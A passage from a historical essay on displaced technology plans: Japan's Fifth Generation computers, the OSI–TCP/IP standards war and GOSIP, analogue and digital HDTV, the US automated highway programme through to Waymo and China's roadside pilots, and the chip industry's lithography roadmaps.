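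Colin Garvey disputes this verdict in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019). He points out that the project never planned commercial products. It was an open, international research programme, but American computer experts portrayed it as an economic threat. Governments in several countries responded by funding their own AI programmes. When Japan did not take over the computer industry, people remembered the project as a failure.

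In 1984 Fuchi told the magazine *Creative Computing* that a national project was the wrong way to seek quick returns, and that ICOT's purpose was to develop basic technology. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the American book that had done much to raise the alarm. He found the Japanese term "knowledge information processing" vague about what the computers would be able to do, and noted that the book predicted more than the planners had. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the book, later co-wrote the critical evaluation of 1993.

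Some of the grander goals came from the Japanese planners, not from foreigners. Warren recalled that the original plan was broad and fuzzy, with some apparently "grandiose" objectives, and that the announcement generated much of the hype. Bibel wrote that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the project's targets. MITI benefited from that excitement in 1981, so it bears some responsibility for the later disappointment.

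Garvey argues convincingly that ICOT did what it had promised. It built the prototype, reached the planned speed and finished a year late because it chose to add a year for evaluation. If the goal was a fast parallel machine for logic programs, the plan succeeded. But that goal specified its own architecture, much like the promise of ten boiling plants in the water ministry's plan. ICOT itself, not American commentators, also made a prediction about computing in general: logical inference would be the kernel function of future knowledge processing. Computers can now answer questions in ordinary language, but they work in a different way, so the case counts as displaced.

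## Official standards for networks and television, 1977–1995

ICOT could finish its machines without finding buyers, but a communications standard is useful only if many people adopt it. Governments that favour a standard therefore often use purchasing rules or law to spread it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they did this for computer networks and high-definition television, and rival designs displaced their choices in both fields.

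### Circuits and datagrams

The historian Andrew Russell describes the networking case in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). In the 1960s, engineers in Britain and the United States invented packet switching, which splits a message into packets, sends them over a shared network and reassembles them at the far end. The telephone system instead reserved a channel for each call. By the 1970s, the engineers disagreed about how far a packet network should imitate the telephone system.

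Suppose a computer sends a file as three packets. In a virtual circuit, the network first sets up a connection to the receiving computer, as in a phone call, and delivers the packets along it in order. A datagram network sets up no connection. Each packet carries the full destination address and travels separately, so the second may arrive before the first and the third may be lost. The computers at the two ends number the packets, sort them and resend any that are missing.

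IBM and the telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits, which suited their existing businesses. Louis Pouzin, who ran a French research network, designed the datagram approach, and an international group of researchers took it up. In 1975 the researchers submitted a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) to the telephone companies' standards body. The body rejected it as too risky and untested, and in 1976 published a standard for virtual circuits. The researchers' chairman, Vint Cerf, went to work for ARPA, the US defence research agency. There he and Robert Kahn developed the datagram protocols now called TCP/IP, and they had to persuade only the agency's contractors.

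### The seven layers

In 1977 British computer companies proposed a new committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They wanted computers from different makers to work together, which would also weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. The project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its chairman, Charles Bachman, began by dividing communication into seven layers, each using the services of the one below. *History of OSI* (Caffarena, 2017) compares them with the four layers of TCP/IP.

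| OSI layer | Job | TCP/IP layer |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Application | Provides services such as e-mail and file transfer | Application |
| 6. Presentation | Converts data between the formats of different computers | Application |
| 5. Session | Opens, organises and closes an exchange | Application |
| 4. Transport | Gets the data to the other computer complete and in order | Transport (TCP) |
| 3. Network | Finds a route across one or more networks | Internet (IP) |
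| 2. Data link | Moves data across a single link | Network access |
| 1. Physical | Turns data into signals on a cable | Network access |

The layers let separate committees work at the same time, and an engineer could replace one layer without redesigning the others. OSI's designers defined the layers before writing protocols for them, while ARPA's researchers started with working protocols. The OSI committee never settled whether connections should use datagrams, which computer engineers wanted, or virtual circuits, which telephone engineers wanted. The standards allowed both, which made them longer and more complicated.

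### The 1985 advice to the Pentagon

In 1978, after four years of development, the US Defense Department made TCP/IP its standard. The National Bureau of Standards, which set standards for civilian agencies, preferred TP-4, OSI's equivalent of TCP. The two agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to settle the matter.

According to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols* (1985), TCP and TP-4 offered essentially similar services, and the council's committee expected no significant difference in performance. ARPA's network had run entirely on TCP since January 1983, while no large operational system used TP-4. The committee nevertheless advised the department to move towards using TP-4 alone.

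The committee's reasons were economic. The Defense Department owned only about 3% of the computers in the US commercial market, so the committee expected manufacturers to build what everyone else wanted. The National Research Council's full report, *RFC 942* (1985), predicted that many companies would sell TP-4 by mid-1986, that buying it would save 30 to 80%, and that there would be little demand for TCP outside the United States. The committee expected the American market for TCP to disappear too if the department switched to TP-4.

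The committee also warned that if the department waited until 1986, TCP would run most of the defence networks of the late 1980s, which would then be expensive to change. It saw this as a reason to commit quickly. A majority wanted new contracts to specify TP-4 at once, while a minority wanted a demonstration first, lasting at most eighteen months. The committee also described a third option, staying with TCP indefinitely, which it thought was the least risky and fastest way to connect the department's own systems but did not recommend.

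The forecast relied heavily on what computer makers said they would do. More than twenty companies had declared support for TP-4, mostly without naming a product or a date. The committee included employees of IBM, Digital Equipment, Honeywell and Control Data. They knew their industry's plans well, but those plans were weak evidence that customers would buy TP-4 products.

The Defense Department was more careful. Postel (1985), *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report*, reproduces the reply of Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense. Latham wrote that TP-4 was not yet a proven commercial product and ordered preparations for the minority's plan to test it first. In a July 1987 memo, published as Latham (1988), *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols*, he allowed OSI protocols as an experimental alternative and planned to make them the only mandatory ones two years after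 they became a federal standard.

### The GOSIP mandate

That federal standard was the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. OSI offered so many options, some of them incompatible, that two products could both follow the standards and still fail to communicate. GOSIP chose one set of options for federal buyers. The government adopted it on 15 February 1989 and began enforcing it on 15 August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. Latham's timetable would have required the armed forces to use OSI from February 1991.

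The rule left agencies room to use other protocols. Cerf and Kevin Mills, an official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the standards bureau was now called, described its limits in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990). It covered new networks and major upgrades, but not existing equipment. Agencies could buy other protocols alongside OSI, their heads could grant waivers, and NIST could not enforce the rule. Cerf and Mills also thought an immediate switch unrealistic because many people already used TCP/IP, few OSI products were in use, and parts of OSI, including its routing standards, were still incomplete.

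In 1994 a panel set up by NIST concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. In *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (1994), Medin circulated the resulting proposal to Internet engineers and urged them to write in support because he expected special interests to oppose it. In May 1995 the government dropped the requirement to buy GOSIP products and accepted Internet standards as an alternative (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, 1995). It withdrew the standard in 1998.

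### Why TCP/IP won

The most obvious advantage of TCP/IP was that working software was free. In the early 1980s ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Anyone who wanted to build OSI equipment had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, and asked which of the two a company's computing director would choose.

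TCP/IP also had a head start in users. In January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting its network's old protocol, which forced its contractors to switch. By 1985 more than 300 computers on the defence network ran TCP. Noel Chiappa, who took part in the early Internet, accepts most of Russell's history but argues in *OSI* (2013) that it pays too little attention to this head start, which encouraged lock-in. Digital Equipment, a leading manufacturer, moved its own networking products to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum, but OSI still did not catch up.

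The order of testing and standardization also mattered. ARPA's researchers first ran TCP in 1974 and revised it several times, largely to fix problems they met in use, before the department made it a standard in 1978. OSI's committees had essentially fixed the design of TP-4 by June 1982, before anyone had run a large network on it. Each OSI standard had to pass four formal stages, and delegates argued even over the difference between "will" and "should". In 1989 Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" In 1992 David Clark described the Internet engineers' method as "rough consensus and running code", a phrase Russell later used in the title of *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*.

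The standards bureau tested OSI's TP-4 protocol in a laboratory, several manufacturers demonstrated it together in July 1984, and the 1985 committee thought its formal specification probably had fewer errors than TCP's. But those tests covered only one protocol, and they could not show how long the rest of the system would take to finish or whether anyone would buy it.

The ARPA researchers also had an easier task. In a 2026 discussion quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), Andrew Sullivan summarised Russell's later book as saying that the Internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the Defense Department, while OSI had a more open process. A committee of rival companies and telephone monopolies from ten countries could not simply have copied ARPA's method. American taxpayers had paid for TCP/IP and the Pentagon had required its use, so its success was not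 a victory of the market over government. The government backed both TCP/IP and OSI, and the mandate that succeeded was the one it issued after years of use.

OSI counts as displaced, although its design was better in at least one respect. IP addresses are 32 bits long, which limits their number to about 4.3 billion, while OSI's equivalent protocol allowed addresses of varying length. In 1992, some leaders of the Internet engineers recommended the OSI protocol to get around this limit. Russell describes a revolt by engineers who disliked anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who helped oversee Internet standards at the time, rejects that account in Crocker (2013), *OSI*. He thought the protocol had a reasonable chance, and says the engineers objected to leaders choosing it before the comparison of candidates was finished. The engineers settled on a new version of IP in 1996, but it carried only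 about 1% of Internet traffic in 2013.

### Analogue high-definition television

High-definition television has a wider picture and about twice as many lines as older television, so a broadcaster has to send several times as much information. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on it in the 1960s and settled on 1,125 lines. NHK developed the MUSE system to fit the picture into a satellite channel.

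MUSE divided the points of the picture into four sets and sent one set at a time. The receiver stored the sets and combined them into the full picture. This worked well for still scenes, but moving objects lost detail because the four sets came from slightly different moments. The receiver did this with digital chips, but the broadcast signal was analogue, meaning that its strength varied continuously with the brightness and colour of the picture.

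In 1986 Japan asked for its picture format to become the world standard. European governments refused, partly to protect their own manufacturers, and started a rival project with companies including Philips, Thomson and Bosch. Its system, HD-MAC, had 1,250 lines, twice as many as existing European television. The plan was for viewers to first buy sets for MAC, an improved analogue system of ordinary sharpness. These sets could also show HD-MAC broadcasts at lower quality, so broadcasters could introduce high definition without losing their audience.

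Analogue looked like the safe choice because digital seemed out of reach. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 points, sent 30 times a second at 24 bits per point, needs about 1.5 billion bits a second. An American television channel can carry about 19 million. A digital system would have to compress the picture nearly eightyfold and reconstruct it in the home on affordable chips. The analogue system MUSE already worked, and NHK began daily trial broadcasts in 1989.

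Europe put its choice into law with a 1986 directive that required the MAC family on satellites built for direct broadcasting to homes. Sky, a British broadcaster, avoided the rule in 1989 by using a satellite of a different legal class, and broadcast in the older PAL system, which viewers' sets could already show. Few people therefore bought the MAC sets meant to prepare the way for HD-MAC. A second directive, in 1992, required HD-MAC for high-definition broadcasts that were not fully digital. The European Commission also proposed spending 850 million ecus, the European currency unit of the time, on the new services. Britain resisted, and in 1993 the governments agreed on 228 million for widescreen television in any format. HD-MAC never went into regular service.

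### The American contest

The United States had no system of its own to defend. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, set up an advisory committee to find a standard for high-definition television, chaired by Richard Wiley, a former FCC chairman. The committee received more than twenty proposals, nearly all analogue. In 1990 the FCC decided that high-definition programmes should have their own channel while the old broadcasts continued. The new signal therefore no longer had to work on old sets, the requirement that had kept Europe on analogue.

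In June 1990, just as entries were closing, the American company General Instrument submitted an all-digital system. Most of a television picture resembles the one before, so the system saved space by predicting each small block of the new picture from a shifted block of the previous one and sending only the shift and a correction. It also discarded fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Within about a year, the other American teams had switched to digital designs.

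The committee's laboratories then tested four digital systems and a version of MUSE adapted to American channels. In February 1993 the committee concluded that the digital systems were better, but that none of the four was clearly the best. The sponsors of the digital systems joined forces that May and built a combined system from the strongest parts. The committee recommended it in November 1995, the FCC adopted most of it in December 1996, and regular broadcasts began in 1998. Analogue broadcasting was planned to end in 2006 but ended in 2009.

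The committee could change direction in 1990 because the FCC had specified the channel size and what the system had to do, but not how to do it. The companies had spent their own money on their designs, and no American law or public budget depended on analogue. Japan found it much harder to change. In February 1994 a senior official in the posts ministry proposed abandoning its analogue MUSE system for digital, but withdrew the proposal within a day, after manufacturers protested. Japan began digital high-definition satellite broadcasts in 2000 and kept MUSE on the air until 2007.

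The delay meant that Japanese viewers could watch high-definition programmes nine years before Americans could. The FCC was also partly lucky to end up with a digital system, because it would almost certainly have chosen an analogue one in 1988, and nobody had planned the schedule around a digital breakthrough.

Late commitment worked for television because no American household yet owned a high-definition set, so no entrant gained an advantage while the contest ran. But while the Pentagon waited for proof of TP-4, more of its computers were running TCP every month, as the 1985 committee had warned. When one design is already spreading, postponing the decision favours it. The Pentagon benefited from the delay because TCP had already run a working network.

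## The automated highway, 1991–1998

The FCC specified what a television signal had to achieve and let companies compete over the method, but Congress made part of the method a requirement when it took up driverless cars. The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 required the Department of Transportation to develop "an automated highway and vehicle prototype" and to have the first automated road or test track running by 1997.

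The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent assessment that the department commissioned, traces the automated highway to a General Motors exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair. In the late 1970s the company used federal money to look for the best design, which it hoped to see in use before 2000, but the government ended the funding in 1980. Over the next decade most engineers came to expect automation to arrive piecemeal, starting with collision-warning devices. The 1991 Act revived the older plan of choosing one design for the whole country and then building it.

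The department wanted to prevent crashes, most of which involve driver error, and to relieve congestion. Americans were driving about two-thirds more miles than twenty years earlier, and by the mid-1990s traffic exceeded the design capacity of more than 45% of urban Interstate highways. Widening a road through a city is slow and expensive. If computers could drive cars closer together than people can, the existing lanes would carry more traffic.

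### The early studies

In 1993 and 1994 the department paid teams from universities and industry to spend a year identifying obstacles to automating highways. The teams thought magnetic markers or overhead wires were the most promising technologies for steering. In the magnetic system, workers bury magnets along the middle of a lane, and sensors under the car's bumper detect them so that a computer can keep the car centred. Magnets still work in the dark and under snow, when a camera may fail to detect the painted lines.

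The teams also concluded that road-based systems could be the cheapest, since all the cars using a lane can share its equipment. They found no insurmountable institutional or social barriers. Their estimates of how much automation could cut crashes on urban Interstates were very uncertain, ranging from 26% to 85%.

The teams expected full automation to evolve from collision warnings and emergency braking, the gradual route that the 1991 Act had tried to bypass. The review's committee later wrote that the department had given too little attention at this stage to whether anyone could choose a national system in less than ten years. Delco, Lockheed and the University of California might have raised the question when they worked on the early studies, but they had a stake in the answer because they then joined the consortium that carried the programme forward.

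### The consortium

The department invited bids in December 1993, and a team led by General Motors beat one led by the technology company TRW. The National Automated Highway System Consortium started work in the autumn of 1994 with nine members:

- Vehicles and electronics: General Motors, Delco Electronics and Hughes Electronics. General Motors owned the other two.
- Roads and construction: the California Department of Transportation, Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff.
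- Systems and research: Lockheed Martin, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley.

The department planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years, and the members were to pay at least 20% of the costs. The consortium had to demonstrate the technology by 1997, compare the possible designs, select one, test a prototype and write the specifications. In 1997 its managers expected to choose a system in 2000, build a prototype highway by 2002 and see the public using automated highways by 2020, according to Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road*.

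The department's funding therefore did not depend on using magnets, but the department had committed to picking a single national system by a fixed date, before anyone knew whether any of the candidates would work outside a test track. *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems* (Cheon, 2003) describes five of the candidates, which differ in how much of the driving is controlled from the road.

| Concept | What the car does | What the road does |
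|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Finds its lane, watches traffic and avoids obstacles, among ordinary cars | Nothing |
| Cooperative | Also exchanges data with nearby cars to coordinate manoeuvres | Little or nothing |
| Infrastructure-supported | Drives in a separate lane and coordinates with nearby cars | Monitors traffic and sends guidance to groups of cars |
| Infrastructure-managed | Requests each lane change | Orders surrounding cars to make room and manages entry and exit |
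| Infrastructure-controlled | Carries out commands | Tracks every car and controls its throttle, brakes and steering |

### Platoons and the throughput model

The number of cars a lane can carry an hour depends on their speed and the distance from the front of one car to the front of the next. The consortium assumed that a lane of human drivers carries 2,200 cars an hour. At 65 miles per hour, that is one car every 156 feet, which leaves most of the lane empty.

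A platoon is a line of cars that travel close together under computer control and exchange data by radio. Suppose each platoon has ten cars, each car is 16 feet long, the gaps between cars are 10 feet, and the platoon stays 200 feet behind the one ahead. Each platoon then takes up 450 feet of road, including the space ahead of it. At 65 miles per hour, about 763 platoons, or some 7,600 cars, pass in an hour. With twenty cars in each platoon, about 9,700 cars pass in an hour, because more cars share each 200-foot space.

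The consortium's computer models, which it reported in June 1997, gave a wide range of results.

| Type of traffic | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2,200 |
| Single automated cars in their own lane | 1,500 to 5,000 |
| Platoons in their own lane | 2,300 to 11,000 |
| Automated cars mixed with human drivers | Little potential for gain |

A very short gap between cars, such as 10 feet, limits how hard they can hit each other. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 miles per hour when the first brakes and radios a warning, so both start braking together. The first slows by 26 feet per second every second and the second, which has worse brakes, by 20. If they start 10 feet apart, they collide at a speed difference of only about 7 miles per hour. If they start 40 feet apart, the difference is about 15. If they start more than 53 feet apart, the second car stops in time. The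 consortium's models showed a similar trade-off. Cars in platoons usually collided more often than single automated cars that communicated with one another, but they had fewer high-speed collisions. Above about 3,500 cars an hour, platoons looked safer overall.

These models left out much of what slows real highways. They included no trucks, and no car entered or left between the start and end of the road. The consortium was still adding both when the review committee examined its work. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a short summary of the review, also points out that automation could not solve the problem of feeding the additional traffic into already congested city streets.

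Platoons also needed their own lanes, which would cost more than the equipment installed in them. A federal manager told Government Technology that equipping a mile of highway would cost less than $10,000, compared with at least $1 million to build a new mile. The consortium estimated that a lane reserved for automated cars would cost about as much as a car-pool lane and would need separate entrance and exit ramps.

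### The San Diego demonstration

In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated its technology on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from the rest of the highway, and engineers had set several thousand magnets into the road. Eight Buick LeSabres carrying members of the public followed the magnets in single file, speeding up, braking and passing in coordination.

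Other teams showed rival designs on the same road. Ohio State University's cars steered partly by radar-reflective tape on the pavement. Toyota built up to automated driving from warning devices and cruise control. Honda's system used cameras and radar for rural roads and switched to magnets for urban ones.

Carnegie Mellon, whose engineers had worked on computer vision for an experimental driverless military vehicle in the 1980s, teamed up with Houston's bus authority. They brought two cars, a minivan and two buses, which they called "free agents" and which needed nothing built into the road. Maki (1997), in *Transportation Initiatives*, reproduces a tour by Chuck Thorpe, one of the Carnegie Mellon engineers. A video camera fed images to a standard PC, less powerful than the one on Thorpe's desk, which detected lane markings, the edge of the shoulder and the joints in the pavement. From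 these it calculated the vehicle's position in its lane and which way the road curved. Radar detected objects ahead. The computer needed both the camera and the radar because, on a bend, an object that is not straight ahead may still be in the car's path.

Thorpe argued for putting the sensors on the vehicle because nobody would buy a car that needed an automated lane until the lane existed, and nobody would build the lane until there were cars to use it. A car with its own sensors could use ordinary roads from the first day, and could also help a human driver on the minor roads where most crashes happen. The review's figures support him on safety, since urban Interstates carried nearly 15% of American traffic but had only 5% of the fatal crashes. Automating them first would have saved relatively few lives.

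He also admitted the main drawback, that free agents would not improve traffic flow much because they would have to keep a normal distance from human drivers. They could close up the gaps, and eventually fill a lane of their own, only once there were many of them. The equipment was expensive too, at roughly $15,000 for a bus, though the engineers hoped to cut the price to about $1,000.

The evidence from 1997 favored magnetic markers over cameras. Jim Rillings, who managed the consortium, told Government Technology that almost everything had worked well, but that cameras were less reliable than the markers "at least in the current state of development". That qualification proved more important than the comparison. The demonstration could not have settled which was better, because the consortium had designed it to display the technology, not to compare systems.

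The demonstration met Congress's deadline. It also accounted for about 15% of the consortium's spending over three years, while federal funding was falling short of the plan.

### Why the programme ended

Support was weakening before the cars reached San Diego. At a workshop in Minneapolis in September 1996, the consortium wanted to narrow its list of designs, but participants preferred to discuss whether automated highways were worth having and were more interested in partial automation. State officials doubted that they could afford separate lanes or persuade voters to accept them. Carmakers and insurers worried about who would be liable for a crash if a computer was driving.

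The department began to rethink the programme in late 1996 and turned towards collision warnings and other driver aids that carmakers could sell within ten years. In December 1997 it told the consortium that all funding would end by September 1998. A gap in the federal transport budget hastened the decision. The review's committee, which was still at work, agreed with it for three reasons:

- Seven years was too short to develop, evaluate and choose a national system when so many technical, social and institutional problems remained.
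- The consortium had to promote automated highways and also judge them objectively.
- It made decisions by consensus, so it could not easily respond to budget cuts, to new government priorities or to its own findings.

The committee considered the consortium's double role as promoter and judge the most serious flaw in its design, and found signs that this had harmed the work. The consortium's own models showed that automated cars in mixed traffic would add little capacity or safety, but it was reluctant to drop this option because it was the only one that spared states from building separate lanes. The consortium also reported that experts at a conference had expected automated highways to have minimal effects on land use, but the committee found no such conclusion in the draft report of the event. The committee wrote that the consortium tended to emphasise findings that favoured early construction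 and play down the others.

The department could not easily correct this bias because it both belonged to the consortium and oversaw it. Nobody outside had reviewed the programme until the department asked for the 1998 assessment. By then, a similar partnership between the government and carmakers to develop a more economical car had been through three outside reviews.

Outsiders had criticised the idea from the start. Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* recalls a 1993 *Washington Post* article by Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. Lowe warned that smart cars and highways might worsen the problems they were meant to solve, and was astonished that nobody had organised any opposition. She was criticising the government's whole programme for computerised transport, which included the automated highway, but the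 consortium later heard similar concerns about traffic and emissions from the planners and environmentalists it consulted.

Some criticism of the consortium is too harsh. It ran a form of parallel development, and the approach that eventually succeeded was demonstrated in San Diego at its invitation. But the department wanted it to settle on one preferred system within a few years, and magnets would still have been the reliable choice in 2000.

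### From desert races to paid rides

DARPA, the defence research agency, instead offered a cash prize to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a set course fastest, and left the method open. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles before it got stuck. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

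The leading vehicles relied heavily on lidar, which measures distance by timing how long laser light takes to bounce back. Unlike a camera, lidar works as well at night as by day and directly measures the shape of its surroundings. Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Its cars combined lidar, radar and cameras with a detailed map the company made in advance. A car could work out its position in the lane to within a few inches by matching its sensor readings to the map.

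The map and sensors thus did the job of the magnets, and the sensors could also detect a child stepping into the lane, which magnets cannot do. The planners of the 1990s meant to keep people and debris out with barriers, which is possible on a special lane but not on a city street. A car needs good sensors to handle a city street, and once it has them, magnets add little.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It started charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver, and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. The consortium had hoped the public would be using automated highways by 2020.

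The service has grown quickly since then. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it announced that it would add almost 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By then its cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). In California it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record for the state, according to Hubbard's calculation from regulators' data (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

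In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, forecast more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal (2026). At the time the company was giving about 400,000.

The cars also still depend partly on people. Hubbard reports that Waymo's staff remotely helped its California cars about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026. In the same data, the cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, including minor ones, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

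Success on the road has been expensive. Hong notes that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo is only part of that division, but the three-month loss was more than fourteen times the roughly $140 million, in 1990s dollars, that the federal government had planned to spend on the consortium over seven years. Even if the consortium had picked the free agents in 1997, it would have needed far more money and time to develop them into a working service.

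Freeways, which the plans of the 1990s treated as the easy case, still cause problems for self-driving cars. Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026, until the end of July. In November, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's cars from freeways after some drove into construction zones (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Magnets would not have solved this problem, because they would have kept marking the old lane through the roadworks. A highway authority that ran the lane could at least have closed it or warned the cars.

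### The missing capacity

The automated highway counts as displaced because the 1991 Act's prototype clause required fully automated driving, and people can now buy rides in self-driving cars that use a different architecture from the one in the Act. The clause did not mention congestion. Judged by the department's other goal, getting more traffic through existing lanes, the automated highway would count as abandoned.

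Waymo's cars travel singly among human drivers, an arrangement that the consortium's models had found to add little capacity. They may also add to traffic. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Ordinary taxis also drive empty, so this does not prove that driverless taxis make congestion worse, but Waymo's service is far from the promised lane that would carry five times as many cars.

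Thorpe expected the gaps between cars to shrink as automated cars became common and began to communicate. That could still happen, but it would require a much larger share of automated cars on the road than today, and cars from different makers would have to rely on one another's signals at distances too short for a person to react.

### China's roadside pilots

China has revived the idea of an intelligent road in another form. In January 2024 five government ministries announced pilots of what they call vehicle-road-cloud integration, and in July they selected 20 cities and groups of cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen. The pilots run until the end of 2026.

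In these systems, cameras, radar and lidar on poles monitor a junction from above. Roadside computers combine their data and send it by radio to passing cars. This data could alert a car to a cyclist hidden from its roof sensors by a bus. A city-wide platform also collects the data to manage traffic. In Cheon's terms, this is closest to the infrastructure-supported design, except that the cars share ordinary streets.

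The pilots revive the roadside approach only in part. China's driverless taxis, such as those of the technology company Baidu, carry their own lidar and cameras and can drive without help from the road. The poles supplement the cars' sensors, so a city can install them gradually without waiting for special lanes. The problem that Thorpe described in 1997 is now milder but remains, because a roadside warning is useful only to cars with a receiver, and carmakers have little reason to fit one until enough junctions transmit warnings.

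## The chip industry's lithography roadmap, 1994–2026

The chip industry rewrote its roadmap every other year, whereas the automated highway consortium had to settle on one design by a fixed date. After the 1992 meeting, the US trade association published a new edition in 1994, and at the end of the decade the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Each edition looked about fifteen years ahead, so the industry's expectations are easy to compare with what its factories later did.

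### How lithography prints a chip

Lithography prints a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A machine shines light through a mask carrying the pattern, and a lens projects it at a quarter of its size onto the wafer, which is coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and the factory etches the uncovered areas, repeating the process for every layer of the chip. In 2005 the roadmap's lithography working group estimated that these steps accounted for 30 to 40% of the cost of making a chip.

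The roadmap measured progress by half pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. At a half pitch of 45 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), each line is about 45 nm wide, with a 45 nm gap beside it. Chip companies also name their products in nanometres, but the names no longer match the real sizes. One "22 nm" processor chip had a half pitch of 40 nm in its finest wiring. In this section, sizes in quotation marks are product names and the others are half pitches.

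The smallest half pitch that a machine can print in one exposure, R, is:

R = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which depends on how wide a cone of light the lens focuses and on what fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the quality of the resist and the design of the mask, and cannot fall below 0.25. According to Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in the twenty years to 2010 engineers raised NA from 0.5 to 1.35, shortened the wavelength from 365 to 193 nm and cut k1 from 0.7 to 0.27.

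Setting k1 to 0.25 gives the best case for each kind of light.

| Light | Gap between lens and wafer | NA | Smallest half pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm | Gas | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 157 nm | Gas | 0.93 | 42 nm |
| 193 nm | Water | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| 13.5 nm (extreme ultraviolet) | Vacuum | 0.33 | 10 nm |

Water under the lens slows the older 193 nm light by a factor of 1.44, which shortens its wavelength to about 134 nm. The 193 nm light can then print finer features than 157 nm light can without a liquid. Water blocks 157 nm light, so the newer 157 nm machines would have needed a different liquid to use the same method.

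### What each edition expected

In ITRS's *Lithography* (2001), the working group expected optical lithography to last through the 65 nm generation, and wrote that this would require moving from 193 to 157 nm light. It judged 45 nm and everything smaller to be "beyond the capabilities of optical lithography". It listed these replacements:

- Extreme ultraviolet (EUV): light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which needs mirrors because lenses absorb it.
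- Electron projection: a beam of electrons that passes through a mask.
- Maskless lithography: electron beams or other tools that write the pattern directly on the wafer.
- Three further methods, using X-rays, ions or electrons, that only single regions were pursuing.

Two years later, ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) moved the optical limit to 32 nm and added immersion, which puts a liquid under the lens, and imprint, which presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist. From ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) onwards, the roadmap listed the options in order of probability. The table gives the main options that five editions, including ITRS's *Lithography* (2007) and ITRS's *Lithography* (2009), listed for three generations. The dates are for memory chips.

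| Edition | 45 nm, due 2010 | 32 nm, due 2013 | 22 nm, due 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | EUV, electron projection, maskless | EUV, electron projection, maskless | EUV, electron projection, maskless, something new |
| 2003 | 157 nm, 193 nm in water, EUV, electron projection, maskless | EUV, 157 nm in liquid, electron projection, imprint, maskless | EUV, electron projection, maskless, imprint, something new |
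| 2005 (ranked) | 193 nm in water, then in other liquids, then EUV or maskless | EUV, then 193 nm in other liquids, then new techniques with water | EUV, then new forms of 193 nm immersion |
| 2007 (ranked) | 193 nm in water, then double patterning | Double patterning, then EUV, then other liquids | EUV, then new forms of 193 nm immersion |
| 2009 (ranked) | 193 nm in water | Double patterning, then EUV | EUV, then double or multiple patterning |
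| Method used | 193 nm in water | 193 nm in water with double patterning | 193 nm in water with double patterning |

The three ranked editions contain nine first choices for these generations. The five made one to six years ahead were right. The four made seven to eleven years ahead were all EUV, and all were wrong. Because those four repeat a single mistake, the result does not give an error rate, but it suggests how far ahead this group could predict correctly.

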